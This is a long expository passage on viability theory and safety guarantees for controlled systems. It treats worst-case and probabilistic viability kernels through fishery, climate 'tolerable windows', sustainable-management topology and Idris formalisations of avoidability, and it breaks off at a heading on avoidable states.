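Here f is the velocity when the controller chooses a and nature chooses b. ∇S points in the direction in which S increases fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase. H is therefore the rate at which S would change along the path if both sides played their best moves. Because of the minimum with 0, looking further ahead can lower S but never raise it. Without the minimum, a path could enter the failure set, leave it before the end, and count as safe.

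*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* covers the case of an unlimited period. If the function converges as the period grows, its sign shows which states belong to the largest safe set, and taking the best action for S in each state gives a safe policy. Viability theorists had reached equivalent results by working directly with sets called discriminating kernels.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that their version is more accurate on a given grid because S is continuous, so one can locate its zero between grid points. They tested this on a game between two vehicles with three state variables, for which an exact solution is known. The average error was less than 3 percent of a grid cell, but the error can go in either direction, so a state near the boundary may be unsafe even if the computed S is positive. Like other grid methods, this one also suffers from the curse of dimensionality.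 In 2005, computations with four or five state variables were slow but feasible.

They also applied the method to air traffic. For each pair of aircraft, they treated one as trying to cause a conflict and the other as trying to avoid it, then swapped the roles. The assumption of a hostile pilot was pessimistic, but in about 1,600 cases based on data from the control centre in Oakland, California, the method caught every potential conflict and raised only three false alarms.

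### Who moves first

Whether a worst-case guarantee is possible can depend on what each side knows when it moves. In the fishery it doesn't, because a harvest of 1 is the safest choice even if the fishers know what kind of year is coming.

Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, use an example in which the state is a whole number that must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the decision maker adds −1 or 1, and a disturbance adds −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the decision maker moves first. From 0, the disturbance can repeat the move and push the state to −2 or 2, so the recursion removes 0 in the first round. From −1 or 1, the only action that rules out immediate failure moves the state to 0, and a disturbance of 0 leaves it there. The second round therefore removes −1 and 1, and the kernel is empty.

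Now suppose the decision maker has a reliable forecast of the next disturbance. From 0, they can cancel a disturbance of 1 by choosing −1, and a disturbance of −1 by choosing 1. Checking the remaining cases shows that they can always stay between −1 and 1, so the kernel, which was empty without the forecast, is now the whole acceptable set.

In continuous time, the advantage of moving second lasts only an instant, but it can still decide the outcome. Hirsch and colleagues analysed a system that can be pictured as a boat drifting at constant speed towards a rock, a single point straight ahead. The helmsman can push the boat sideways at any speed up to 1, and so can the current. If an opponent sets the current after seeing the helmsman's push, they can always cancel it, and the boat hits the rock. The boat misses if the helmsman can react to the current, because he can push in the same direction.

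Mitchell and colleagues give this advantage to nature, whose strategy may depend on the controller's present action but not on future ones. This may be too pessimistic, since real controllers usually react only to the state, but Mitchell and colleagues would rather call too many states unsafe than too few. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) learn a safety function from data and also let the disturbance depend on the controller's action.

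The boat example also shows a gap in the 2005 theorem. Suppose the current can only run at full speed to the left or to the right. The helmsman first steers straight ahead and lets the current carry the boat to one side. He then pushes at full speed towards that side, so the current can at most hold the boat where it is, and the boat misses the rock. But S is still 0, because a current that alternates rapidly can bring the boat as close to the rock as one likes. A value of 0 should mean that nature can force a collision. Hirsch and colleagues, who include Claire Tomlin from the 2005 paper, therefore apply the convexity condition from Aubin's theory to the velocities that nature can produce for each action of the controller. They do not consider the gap an immediate concern for practitioners.

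### Maximizing the chance of success

Sometimes no policy can guarantee that a system will stay within its limits. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) studies a building in which only one room can be heated at a time and each room has to stay within a temperature range. The disturbances in the model are normally distributed and can be arbitrarily large, so the worst-case kernel is empty however good the heating is. The paper instead looks for the policy with the highest probability of keeping all the rooms in range for a given number of steps.

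To calculate this, one gives each acceptable state a 1 and each failure state a 0, and multiplies the numbers along the path. The product is 1 if the process never fails and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of never failing. The best achievable probability for n steps follows from backward induction:

P₀(x) = 1 and Pₙ(x) = maxₐ Σ p(x′ | x, a) Pₙ₋₁(x′) if x is acceptable,
Pₙ(x) = 0 if x is a failure state,

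where p(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to x′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

Suppose each year in the fishery is bad with probability 0.1, whatever the previous years were like. A larger stock is never worse for survival, so the fishers should always take 1 unit. For a stock of 3 and four years, the recursion gives 0.9 × P₃(3) + 0.1 × P₃(2) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81. The other values follow in the same way:

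| Stock | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Doyen and De Lara define the *stochastic viability kernel* at confidence level β as the set of states from which some policy succeeds with probability at least β. For ten years of fishing, this kernel is {4, 5} at β = 0.8, {5} at 0.95, and empty at 0.99.

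The recursion also shows how much a larger first-year catch lowers the chance of success. Fishers with a stock of 5 who want to last four years are certain to succeed if they take 1 unit every year. If they take 2 in the first year and 1 in each later year, their chance is 0.99. If they take 3 in the first year, it is 0.81, and if they take 4 or 5, it is 0. At a confidence level of 0.95, they can therefore take up to 2 units in the first year.

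Small risks add up over time. Doyen and De Lara return to their example with the numbers −1, 0 and 1, now giving disturbances of −1 and 1 a probability of 1 percent each. They report a chance of about 67 percent of lasting 40 steps from 0. This figure appears to come from an error in their transition matrix. The matrix usually keeps the state at 0, but every action should move it away from 0 when there is no disturbance. With the correct entries, the chance of lasting 40 steps is about 82 percent. That leaves a failure risk of about 18 percent, which is considerable for a system that is rarely disturbed.

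### Why certainty does not depend on the probabilities

In a system with finitely many states and actions, success with probability one is the same as success in the worst case. For zero steps, both conditions hold in exactly the acceptable states. Suppose they agree for n − 1 steps. Pₙ(x) is an average of numbers that are at most 1, so it can equal 1 only if, for some action, Pₙ₋₁(x′) = 1 for every outcome x′ with positive probability. By assumption, all these outcomes are safe for n − 1 steps in the worst case, so x is safe for n steps. The converse is immediate, so the two conditions agree for every n.

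The probability-one and worst-case guarantees also agree over an unlimited period. A policy that lasts forever with probability one also lasts any given number of steps with probability one, so its starting state remains after every round of the worst-case recursion. In a finite system, the states that remain after every round are exactly the kernel.

Certainty therefore depends only on which outcomes are possible. The table of guaranteed years is the same whether a bad year comes every second year on average or once in a million years. Five bad years in a row are enough to empty the sea, whatever the starting stock, and such a run has a positive probability, even though an endless run of bad years has probability zero.

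The two notions can differ when disturbances are continuous, because a possible value can have probability zero. Doyen and De Lara therefore equate them only if the possible sequences of disturbances can be listed one by one and each has a positive probability.

The same reasoning shows why the fishery cannot last forever. The chance that all the years in a given five-year period are bad is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, so the chance of surviving k such periods is at most 0.99999ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. The actual chance of survival falls much faster. Starting from a stock of 5 and taking 1 unit a year, the fishers run out of fish after 32 years on average.

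More generally, if the worst-case kernel of a finite system is empty, the chance of lasting forever is 0 under every policy. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a corresponding result for systems with continuous states and no decision maker. They assume continuous dynamics and independent disturbances that come from a known compact set and have a positive probability of falling near any point of it. Under these assumptions, some starting point has a positive chance of staying in a compact safe set forever if and only if the set contains a non-empty part that the state cannot leave under any possible disturbance. A process that starts outside that part can still have a good chance of lasting forever, provided it has a good chance of reaching that part before it fails.

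This equivalence holds for staying in a set, but not for reaching one. Suppose the fishers stop fishing at a stock of 3 and wait for it to grow to 4. An ordinary year will come with probability one, but no number of years is certain to include one, so in the worst case they wait forever.

### Choosing between the two notions

Worst-case analysis needs a list of possible outcomes. If the list includes every conceivable disaster, the kernel is often empty and the analysis cannot help anyone choose. If it leaves out rare disasters, the guarantee holds only as long as they do not happen. For example, fishers with a stock of 5 can guarantee ten years if they assume that at most two of the first eight years will be bad. The chance that this assumption holds is 0.96, the same figure as in the table above, so excluding the rarer outcomes means accepting a 4 percent risk.

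Worst-case analysis can also be too pessimistic about parameters that are unknown but constant. Mitchell and colleagues point out that their method treats such a parameter as if it could change abruptly at any time.

The probabilistic approach still gives an answer when nothing is certain, but it requires probabilities that may be hard to estimate. If the probability of a bad year is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the chance of lasting ten years falls from 0.43 to 0.17 for a stock of 3, and from 0.96 to 0.80 for a stock of 5. The calculation also assumes that bad years are independent. If one bad year makes another more likely, the state should include last year's conditions.

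Answers about "forever" are especially sensitive to small changes in probability. If bad years never occur, a stock of 3 is certain to last forever. If they occur with a probability of one in a million, the chance of lasting a thousand years is still 0.999, but the chance of lasting forever is 0. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* explains that, for this reason, error bounds for a limited period cannot in general be extended to an unlimited one. It is also unsafe to run the recursion only until the numbers seem to stop changing. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (Grover, Křetínský and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most widely used programs for such problems could once return arbitrarily wrong results even for finite systems.

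Choosing the confidence level and the number of years is also a value judgement. A fisher near retirement may accept a plan with an 80 percent chance of lasting ten years, while a young one may not. The criterion treats a failure in the first year and one in the tenth as equally bad.

One can combine the two approaches when only some of the uncertainty has known probabilities. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* calculates the best probability of success against an opponent who always makes the most harmful move. In the fishery, advisers might know only that the probability of a bad year lies between 0.05 and 0.2. If the probability can take any value in this range each year, the fishers still have at least a 0.64 chance of lasting four years from a stock of 3, and at least a 0.96 chance from a stock of 4.

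## Limits in place of cost-benefit analysis: climate and fisheries from 1998

Viability theory only needs someone to say which states are acceptable. Climate economists in the 1990s usually used cost-benefit analysis, which needs a common measure of climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. Researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany thought governments were unlikely to agree on such a measure. They proposed asking governments for limits instead, and working out which policies would stay within all of them. Soon afterwards, economists began to study fisheries in a similar way.

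### The tolerable windows approach

The German Advisory Council on Global Change, a group of scientists who report to the German government, suggested the method in 1995. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber of the Potsdam Institute discussed it in 1998 under the name "tolerable windows". In 1999, Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*. They started from the climates that people would tolerate and calculated backwards to the emissions, whereas many climate studies started from an emissions scenario and calculated the warming it would cause.

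They took their limits from the council. Under the heading "preservation of Creation", the council wanted the global mean temperature to stay within the range of past ice ages and warm periods, widened by half a degree at each end. That puts the maximum at 16.6 degrees Celsius, 2 degrees above the pre-industrial level. To prevent excessive costs from climate damage, the council also limited warming to 0.2 degrees per decade. The permitted rate falls to zero over the last degree before the maximum.

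The climate model has three equations:

F′ = E,
C′ = 0.00151 F + 0.47 E − 0.0215 (C − 290),
T′ = 0.087 ln(C/290) − 0.017 (T − 14.6).

E is annual emissions and F is all emissions so far, both in billions of tonnes of carbon. C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and T is the temperature. New emissions raise the concentration at once, and the ocean gradually absorbs most of them. The temperature slowly follows the concentration.

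The long-run limit follows from these equations. For the temperature to stay at 16.6 degrees, ln(C/290) must equal 0.017 × 2 / 0.087, so C must be 429 ppm. For the concentration to stay there without further emissions, F must be 1,975 billion tonnes. Humanity had emitted 426 billion by 1995, which left about 1,550 billion, less than half of the estimated 3,500 billion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuel resources.

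The limit on the rate of warming determines how soon people can use this amount. If emissions can take any value, the largest total at every later date comes from emitting 125 billion tonnes immediately. This raises the concentration to about 419 ppm, at which the temperature rises by exactly 0.2 degrees per decade. Afterwards, emissions must follow the boundary of the window. Nobody could carry out such a plan, but it is the correct answer for the limits given, so the absurd result means that some limits are missing. The council recommended a smoother path, with a three-year transition from 2000 and then cuts of 0.91 percent a year until 2155. It costs surprisingly little of the total:

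| Emissions after 1995, billion tonnes of carbon | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 475 | 640 | 865 |
| Smooth path | 370 | 585 | 800 |

Petschel-Held and colleagues then added a limit on the economic burden by letting annual emissions rise or fall by at most 2 percent a year. Under this limit, business as usual could continue for at most 15 years, until about 2010, and emissions would then have to fall by 2 percent a year for a long time. If the world started cutting emissions at once, 0.7 percent a year would be enough.

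Lowering the permitted rate of warming to 0.1 degrees per decade left no emission path that met the limit. The path with the least warming cuts emissions by 2 percent a year from the start. In the equations above, even this path breaks the new limit after about seven years, and every other path does so at least as soon. Governments would therefore have to accept either faster warming or faster cuts.

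An emissions path can stay within the permitted range in every year and still break a limit. In the model, for example, emissions can reach 6.1 billion tonnes in 2200 only if they first fall by 2 percent a year until 2105 and then rise by 2 percent a year. To describe the permissible paths, Petschel-Held and colleagues used differential inclusions, the mathematics of Aubin's theory, because it had powerful theorems on whether solutions exist and how to find them. They also checked that the climate could remain in the window after the planning period ended, which amounts to checking that the final state is viable.

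The model covers only carbon dioxide and leaves out natural climate variations. Petschel-Held and colleagues called all their numbers provisional, and the figure of 1,550 billion tonnes should not be taken as a current carbon budget.

### Fisheries that must cover their costs

Béné, Doyen and Gabay (2001), in *A viability analysis for a bio-economic model*, applied the viability kernel to a fishery. They set biological and economic constraints and identified the states from which a fishery can satisfy both indefinitely. Fisheries economists had usually looked for an equilibrium or the most profitable catch.

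The continuous fishery used earlier shows what an economic constraint does. As before, the stock x grows by x(1 − x) per year. Suppose now that the catch equals the fishing effort e times the stock, that a unit of catch sells for 1, and that the fleet pays 0.2 per unit of effort plus fixed costs of 0.07 a year. It covers its costs if

e (x − 0.2) ≥ 0.07.

Suppose also that the fleet is too small for an effort above 1. It can then break even only when the stock is at least 0.27.

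| Stock | Effort needed to break even | Catch at that effort | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.270 | 0.197 |
| 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.245 | 0.202 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | 0.240 |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.105 | 0.240 |

The viability kernel runs from a stock of 0.3 to 1. Between 0.27 and 0.3, the fleet can cover its costs this year, but only by catching fish faster than the stock grows. As fish become scarcer, each day at sea brings in less, so the fleet has to fish harder and the stock declines faster. At 0.3, the only permissible effort is 0.7. When the stock is above 0.3, the fishers can choose any effort that covers their costs, as long as they reduce it to 0.7 by the time the stock falls to 0.3.

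A biologist who only wanted the stock to stay above 0.1 would consider every stock above that level viable, because the fleet could stop fishing. The demand for an income raises the minimum to 0.3. An economic constraint can therefore require more fish in the sea than a biological one.

Béné and colleagues also measured how serious overexploitation is by the "time of crisis", the time a fishery spends violating its constraints. In the example, a fleet that finds the stock at 0.28 can stay in port, making a loss, for about five weeks until the stock recovers to 0.3. Recovery to that level takes 1.35 years from a stock of 0.1 and 3.75 years from 0.01. An extinct stock never recovers, and Béné and colleagues identified such irreversible cases in their model too.

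Real fisheries often catch several species together. Vincent Martinet and co-authors studied trawlers in the Bay of Biscay that fish for *Nephrops*, a small lobster, and catch young hake by accident. A limit meant to protect the hake therefore also restricts the lobster fishery. The number of young animals joining each stock varies unpredictably, and the model includes this uncertainty, as stochastic viability does.

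The method has spread beyond European fisheries. Doyen (2023), in *Economics of Biodiversity*, lists applications to coastal fishing in French Guiana, farmland birds in France, and ecosystem services in Nouvelle-Aquitaine. The constraints vary with the case. SEAVIEW's *Ecoviability scenarios* mentions extinction thresholds, a guaranteed income and food security, and notes that applying the same constraints to present and future years also protects future generations.

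### States that need management and states beyond saving

The viability kernel does not distinguish a system that looks after itself from one that needs constant attention. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, made this distinction by comparing two kinds of path: the "default" path that the system takes if nobody intervenes, and the paths that management can bring about. They picture humanity in a boat that can drift or row, and name the regions accordingly:

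| Region | What is possible from there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays acceptable without management |
| Glade | Management can reach a shelter without leaving the acceptable set |
| Lake | Management can keep the system acceptable forever, or reach a shelter by way of unacceptable states |
| Backwater | Management can keep the system acceptable forever but can never reach a shelter |
| Eddy | Management can return to acceptable states again and again but cannot stay there |
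| Abyss | The system ends up in a trench whatever anyone does |
| Trench | No acceptable state is reachable |

Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together correspond roughly to the viability kernel. Management can bring the system back from some states outside the kernel after a period of failure. For example, the fishery with a stock of 0.28 is doomed if the fleet must always cover its costs, but it can recover if the fleet may make a temporary loss.

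In a lake, a decision-maker faces a choice that cannot be identified from the kernel alone. Heitzig and colleagues illustrate it with an invented model of two plant species that compete for land, each changing the soil to its own advantage. Plants must cover more than 65 percent of the land to secure a minimum harvest. With normal harvesting, the less productive species settles at 52 percent. Halving the harvest rate raises its cover to 79 percent, but only while the restriction lasts. The more productive species reaches 79 percent even with normal harvesting. A government could bring about a lasting change by protecting this species for a while, but neither species grows well during the transition, so the harvest is too small. The government must choose between an uninterrupted harvest that depends on permanent regulation and a secure harvest after a period of shortage. Heitzig and colleagues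 suggest that replacing fossil fuels could present a similar choice if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off.

The result depends on the limit as well as on the plants. At a minimum cover of 45 percent, the less productive species no longer needs protection, and the lake becomes a second shelter.

In another of their models, a cheap, dirty technology competes with a clean one, and each becomes cheaper the more people have used it. A subsidy that halves the clean technology's cost factor can make it win, but only if the dirty one is not too far ahead. At some starting points, use of the dirty technology is still below the permitted level but will rise above it and stay there whether or not the government pays the subsidy. These states belong to the abyss, and an earlier subsidy could have prevented this.

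Heitzig and colleagues also applied their terms to "planetary boundaries", a widely used set of limits on human pressures on the Earth, such as the carbon dioxide concentration. These limits describe the acceptable set, but in their view a truly safe operating space for humanity would be a shelter, which is usually smaller. The shelter's borders also depend on one another. In a simple carbon model, for example, how much carbon the air can safely hold depends on how much the land holds. *Setting up the physical principles of resilience in a model* (2026) describes recent research on how such boundaries interact and further shrink the safe space.

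Drawing these regions by hand is practical only for very small models. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* redefines the main regions in terms of viability kernels and capture basins, so Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm can calculate them.

### When optimal, sustainable and safe policies differ

In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) used a simple model to compare a government that maximizes welfare with one that stays within limits. The environment in the model is either prosperous or degraded, and society can put high or low pressure on it.

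In the prosperous state, low pressure earns a reward of r_l with no risk of collapse. High pressure earns a larger reward, r_h, but in each step the environment collapses with probability δ, and society then earns nothing. In the degraded state society earns nothing, and the environment can recover only under low pressure, with probability ρ per step. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. Barfuss and colleagues compare a risky policy, which applies high pressure while the environment is prosperous, with a cautious policy, which always applies low pressure. They scale all values so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1.

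The cautious policy is worth r_l in the prosperous state. The risky policy is worth

r_h (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ) in the prosperous state, and
r_h (1 − δ)ργ / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ) in the degraded state.

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state. It is *sustainable* if every state it eventually visits is worth at least a minimum, r_min, which someone has to choose. It is *safe* if it eventually visits only the prosperous state. The following cases, with r_h = 1 and r_l = 0.5, show how these criteria can disagree:

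| Case | Value of the risky policy (prosperous; degraded) | Optimal | Sustainable | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow collapse, no recovery: δ = 0.02, ρ = 0, γ = 0.97, r_min = 0.3 | 0.60; 0 | risky | cautious | cautious |
| The same with faster collapse: δ = 0.05 | 0.36; 0 | cautious | cautious | cautious |
| Faster collapse and higher needs: δ = 0.05, r_min = 0.7 | 0.36; 0 | cautious | neither | cautious |
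| Quick recovery: δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.2, γ = 0.99, r_min = 0.3 | 0.77; 0.73 | risky | both | cautious |

When collapse is slow, a policy that eventually ruins the environment for good can be optimal, because the collapse will probably happen late enough for discounting to make it unimportant. If recovery is impossible and low pressure earns half as much as high pressure, the formulas make the risky policy optimal if the environment would last, on average, for more than 1/(1 − γ) steps under high pressure. That is 20 steps for a discount factor γ of 0.95, but 100 steps for 0.99. Two economists who agree completely about the environment can therefore give opposite advice if they discount the future differently.

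Barfuss and colleagues found that all combinations of optimal or not, sustainable or not, and safe or not can occur even without discounting future rewards. For example, if a society needs 0.7 to live decently, a cautious policy that yields 0.5 is not enough, however safe it is.

Barfuss and colleagues also estimated where three real systems might lie in their model, treating each time step as a year and allowing a range of values for the discount factor and the rewards. For farming that degrades the soil, they assumed that collapse takes about 100 years and recovery about 300. The risky policy is then very likely to be optimal, but neither sustainable nor safe. For fisheries, with about 20 years to collapse and 50 to recover, the result depends too much on the other parameters to draw a conclusion. The climate lies close to the point where the optimal policy switches between cautious and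 risky. If collapse under high emissions would take about 20 years or less, all three criteria favour caution, but if it would take 50 years or more, the risky policy is likely to be optimal.

These applications are rough. Barfuss and colleagues call it a huge simplification to treat the climate as a single tipping element. They also drew all the parameters evenly between 0 and 1, and found that the most common form of disagreement was an optimal policy that is neither sustainable nor safe. The parameters of real systems are not distributed this way, so the ranking is little evidence of which disagreements are most common in practice. The model does show that a policy can maximize welfare without being safe, and can be safe without providing a decent living.

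Their definition of sustainability also needs rewards and a discount factor. Only the safety criterion needs neither, but under it the risky policy is unsafe even if the chance of collapse is one in a million per year. A society that insists on safety therefore gives up half its income to avoid a very small risk.

### Whether limits hide a valuation

Setting a limit requires a judgement about what outcomes are worth. A limit of 2 degrees makes 1.9 degrees acceptable and 2.1 unacceptable, whatever it would cost to avoid the difference. Petschel-Held and colleagues concede that this is consistent with maximizing welfare only if damage rises extremely steeply at the limit. They note that even where a catastrophe is possible, such as the melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet, nobody can locate the threshold reliably, so the risk increases gradually with temperature.

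Choosing the limits can also require the estimates that the approach was meant to avoid. To justify a limit of 0.2 degrees per decade, the German council started from published studies that put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 2 percent of GDP. Because these studies left out droughts, floods and storms, Petschel-Held and colleagues argue that the true figure might be 4 to 5 percent, and that this is a reasonable upper limit. They compare it with West Germany's annual transfers to East Germany in the early 1990s, which had stretched the country's finances as far as they could go. But the results are very sensitive to this limit, since halving it left no permissible path. The IPCC's Third Assessment Report accordingly described the approach as an extended form of cost-benefit analysis, in which people state how much climate change they will accept and how much they will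 pay to prevent it.

Luc Doyen and Vincent Martinet showed in 2012 that viability is closely related to *maximin*, the principle of making the worst year as good as possible. In the continuous fishery, suppose fishers want to catch at least h every year. A stock of 0.3 grows by 0.21 a year, so they can do this forever if h is at most 0.21. That is also the stock's maximin value, the highest catch they can guarantee every year. In general, a state belongs to the viability kernel for a minimum catch of h exactly when its maximin value is at least h. Someone who sets a minimum catch and calculates the kernel is therefore applying a view of fairness between generations in which a rich year cannot make up for a poor one.

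Defenders of limits accept that setting them involves judgement, and Petschel-Held and colleagues repeatedly say that it is not a task for science alone. They reply that limits require a less demanding judgement than a complete measure of welfare does. One can state a minimum supply of food or water in physical units without deciding how much money food is worth. In *Towards a Computational Theory of GSS* (2014), Jansson, Ionescu and Botta similarly argued for seeking policies that provably avoid harmful states instead of relying on "questionable" estimates of costs and benefits. The theory of avoidability grew out of this concern, and Botta and colleagues find the idea of avoidability implicit in Schellnhuber's tolerable windows.

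Defenders also argue that people can agree on a limit for different reasons. Petschel-Held and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without first working out the trade-offs in detail. This shows that governments can negotiate limits, but not that the limits are good. Some limits are also easier to agree on than others. The collapse of a major ocean current is a natural limit, but there is no obvious threshold for how much emission cuts may cost.

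Where the threshold is uncertain, people can limit the probability of failure instead, though they still have to decide how low that probability must be. Petschel-Held and colleagues give the example of Dutch law, which they say entitles citizens to protection against a once-in-a-century flood, but hardly against one of biblical dimensions.

Finally, setting limits can show that people's demands are incompatible. A cost-benefit analysis always ranks some policy first, even if that policy fails to meet a demand that some people consider essential. With limits, sometimes no policy is permissible, as when warming was limited to 0.1 degrees per decade and emission cuts to 2 percent a year. Negotiators then know that they must relax at least one of the two limits. They can calculate how far each would have to move, but to choose between them they must go back to weighing climate damage against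 the cost of cutting emissions.

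## Avoidability defined: Botta, Jansson and Ionescu, 2017

Governments set limits on warming to avoid harmful future states, and these limits make sense only if those states can still be avoided. Botta and colleagues pointed out that "avoidable" had no established technical meaning, and in 2017 they proposed one that does not need a reward function. They wrote their definitions in a programming language, so a computer can check every proof that uses them.

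### Why advisers need exact definitions

Botta and colleagues argued that scientists who advise governments on matters such as emissions agreements, financial taxes and epidemics use words such as "sustainable" and "avoidable" loosely. As a result, a government does not know exactly what to expect if it follows the advice. With exact definitions, it could hold the advisers to what they promised.

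The word "avoidable" matters especially in climate policy. Botta and colleagues observe that mitigation and adaptation both rest on some idea of avoidability. Mitigation means avoiding dangerous levels of greenhouse gases, while adaptation means avoiding the harm a changed climate could do. They suggest the idea could also help in finance, where regulators still have no clear definition of stability but could ask whether particular dangerous conditions are avoidable.

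A small example from their work shows why they wanted to do without rewards. At each step, a government either freezes emissions or increases them by one unit. The world starts in a good state, and if it turns bad, it stays bad. As long as total emissions are zero, a good world stays good with a probability of 99 percent per step. Once the government has increased emissions, this probability is only 10 percent in every later step.

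To find the best policy, Botta and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 to a step that ends in a good world and 0.5 to a step that ends in a bad one, plus 0.1 for freezing emissions or 0.3 for increasing them. With five steps to plan, a government in a good world should then freeze emissions for the first four steps and increase them at the fifth. But if the reward for increasing emissions were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the government should increase them at every step. Botta and colleagues chose this number for illustration, but real advisers would have to estimate it. The rewards don't affect whether the government can avoid a bad world, which depends only on the transition rules.

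### Definitions as types, proofs as programs

Botta and colleagues used the programming language Idris. In most languages, a type is a general category such as "whole number" or "list", but in Idris a type can also depend on a value. For example, the type `State 3` contains the states that can occur at step 3, and `State 4` may contain different ones.

This flexibility allows a programmer to write a logical statement as a type, whose values are the proofs of the statement. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that something exists is a pair of the thing itself and a proof that it has the required property. A proof in Idris that a state is avoidable must therefore include an alternative to that state. Idris checks all types before it runs a program, so it rejects a faulty proof just as it rejects an attempt to multiply a number by a word.

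An early manuscript by Botta and colleagues defines viability for one or more steps in a single line:

`Viable {t} (S m) x = ∃ (λy ⇒ All (Viable m) (step t x y))`

`S m` stands for m + 1, y for an action, and `step t x y` for the possible next states. The line means that x is viable for m + 1 steps if there is an action y whose possible next states are all viable for m steps.

### Viability and reachability

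By definition, every state is viable for 0 steps. From this, the line above gives the states that are viable for one step, then two, and so on.

The published version adds that the action must have at least one possible outcome. Without this condition, an action with no outcomes would count as leading only to viable states, because a statement about all members of an empty list is automatically true. A state where the process breaks down could then appear viable for any number of steps.

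Botta and colleagues explain in a companion paper that they came to need the notion of viability when they extended a program for sequential decisions to problems in which the available states change over time. A computer-checked proof has to justify the claim that the decision maker always has another move, which an informal proof can just assume. They chose not to use the word "sustainable", and left it to climate scientists and decision makers to define that term for their own field.

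A state x is a *predecessor* of a state x′ at the next step if some action in x has x′ among its possible outcomes. A future state is *reachable from* the present state if a chain of predecessors links the two. Every state is reachable from itself in zero steps.

Viability and reachability treat uncertainty differently. An action helps make a state viable only if all its possible outcomes are good enough, but one possible outcome is enough to make a state reachable.

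Botta and colleagues illustrate both notions with the five columns from their earlier example, where the decision maker moves left, right or straight ahead at every step. In this version, the process can start in any column, but only column e exists at time 3 and only columns a, b and c exist at time 6. All five exist again from time 7 on.

| Time | Columns that exist | Columns that are reachable | Columns from which the process must soon end |
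|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e | a (after 2 steps) |
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e | a, b (after 1 step) |
| 2 | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c (at once) |
| 3 | e | e | none |
| 4 | a, b, c, d, e | d, e | none |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | c, d, e | e (at once) |
| 6 | a, b, c | b, c | none |
| 7 | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d | none |

At time 2, only columns d and e are close enough to column e to reach it by time 3. Columns a, b and c are therefore dead ends, meaning no action is available there. Someone who starts in column a can get no further than column c in two moves, so column a at time 0 is viable for two steps but not three. Column e at time 5 is also a dead end, because columns d and e are missing at time 6.

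Botta and colleagues build these notions into their definition of a policy. The first of n policies gives an action only for states that are reachable and viable for n steps, along with a proof that every possible outcome of that action is viable for the remaining n − 1 steps. They describe this proof as a guarantee for the decision maker. In the example, a policy for the first of three or more steps must move right from column b, because moving left or straight ahead leads to a dead end at time 2. It gives no action for column a, since nobody can take three steps from there. If a programmer makes this policy move left from b, Idris rejects the program because no valid proof exists.

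Because the guarantee makes the theory harder to read, *On the correctness of monadic backward induction* (2020) presents a simpler version in which a policy gives an action for every state. It describes this version as less general, because the original conditions on policies can handle states without actions and transitions without outcomes.

### One definition for three kinds of transition

Botta and colleagues treat the result of every transition as a container of possible next states, so one theory covers deterministic, non-deterministic and stochastic problems. When the outcome is certain, the container holds exactly one state.

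Defining viability and reachability only requires checking whether a container is empty, whether it contains a given state, and whether all its members have a given property. These checks work for all three kinds of container, so the definitions stay the same. "Some outcome" and "all outcomes" mean the same thing when the outcome is certain. When several outcomes are possible, viability becomes a worst-case guarantee, and the size of the probabilities affects neither viability nor reachability.

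Following a process over several steps also requires combining the uncertainty from each step. Botta and colleagues do this with a *monad*, a standard structure from mathematics and programming. Suppose the stock is 5, the fishers take 1 unit a year, and each year is bad with probability 0.1. After one year, the stock is 5 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. Each of these stocks leads to its own distribution for the second year, which gives a distribution of distributions. The monad combines these into a single distribution, in which the stock is 5 with probability 0.81, 4 with probability 0.18, and 3 with probability 0.01. For a plain list, the corresponding operation joins several lists into one.

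Advisers can use this to list every possible history, or course of events, under a given policy. In the emissions example, there are six possible histories over five steps if the government follows the best policy. The world stays good in one, which has a probability of about 95 percent, and turns bad at a different step in each of the others. If someone later supplies cost estimates, advisers can calculate the cost of each history, and from these the lowest, highest or average cost of avoiding certain states.

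### What makes a state avoidable

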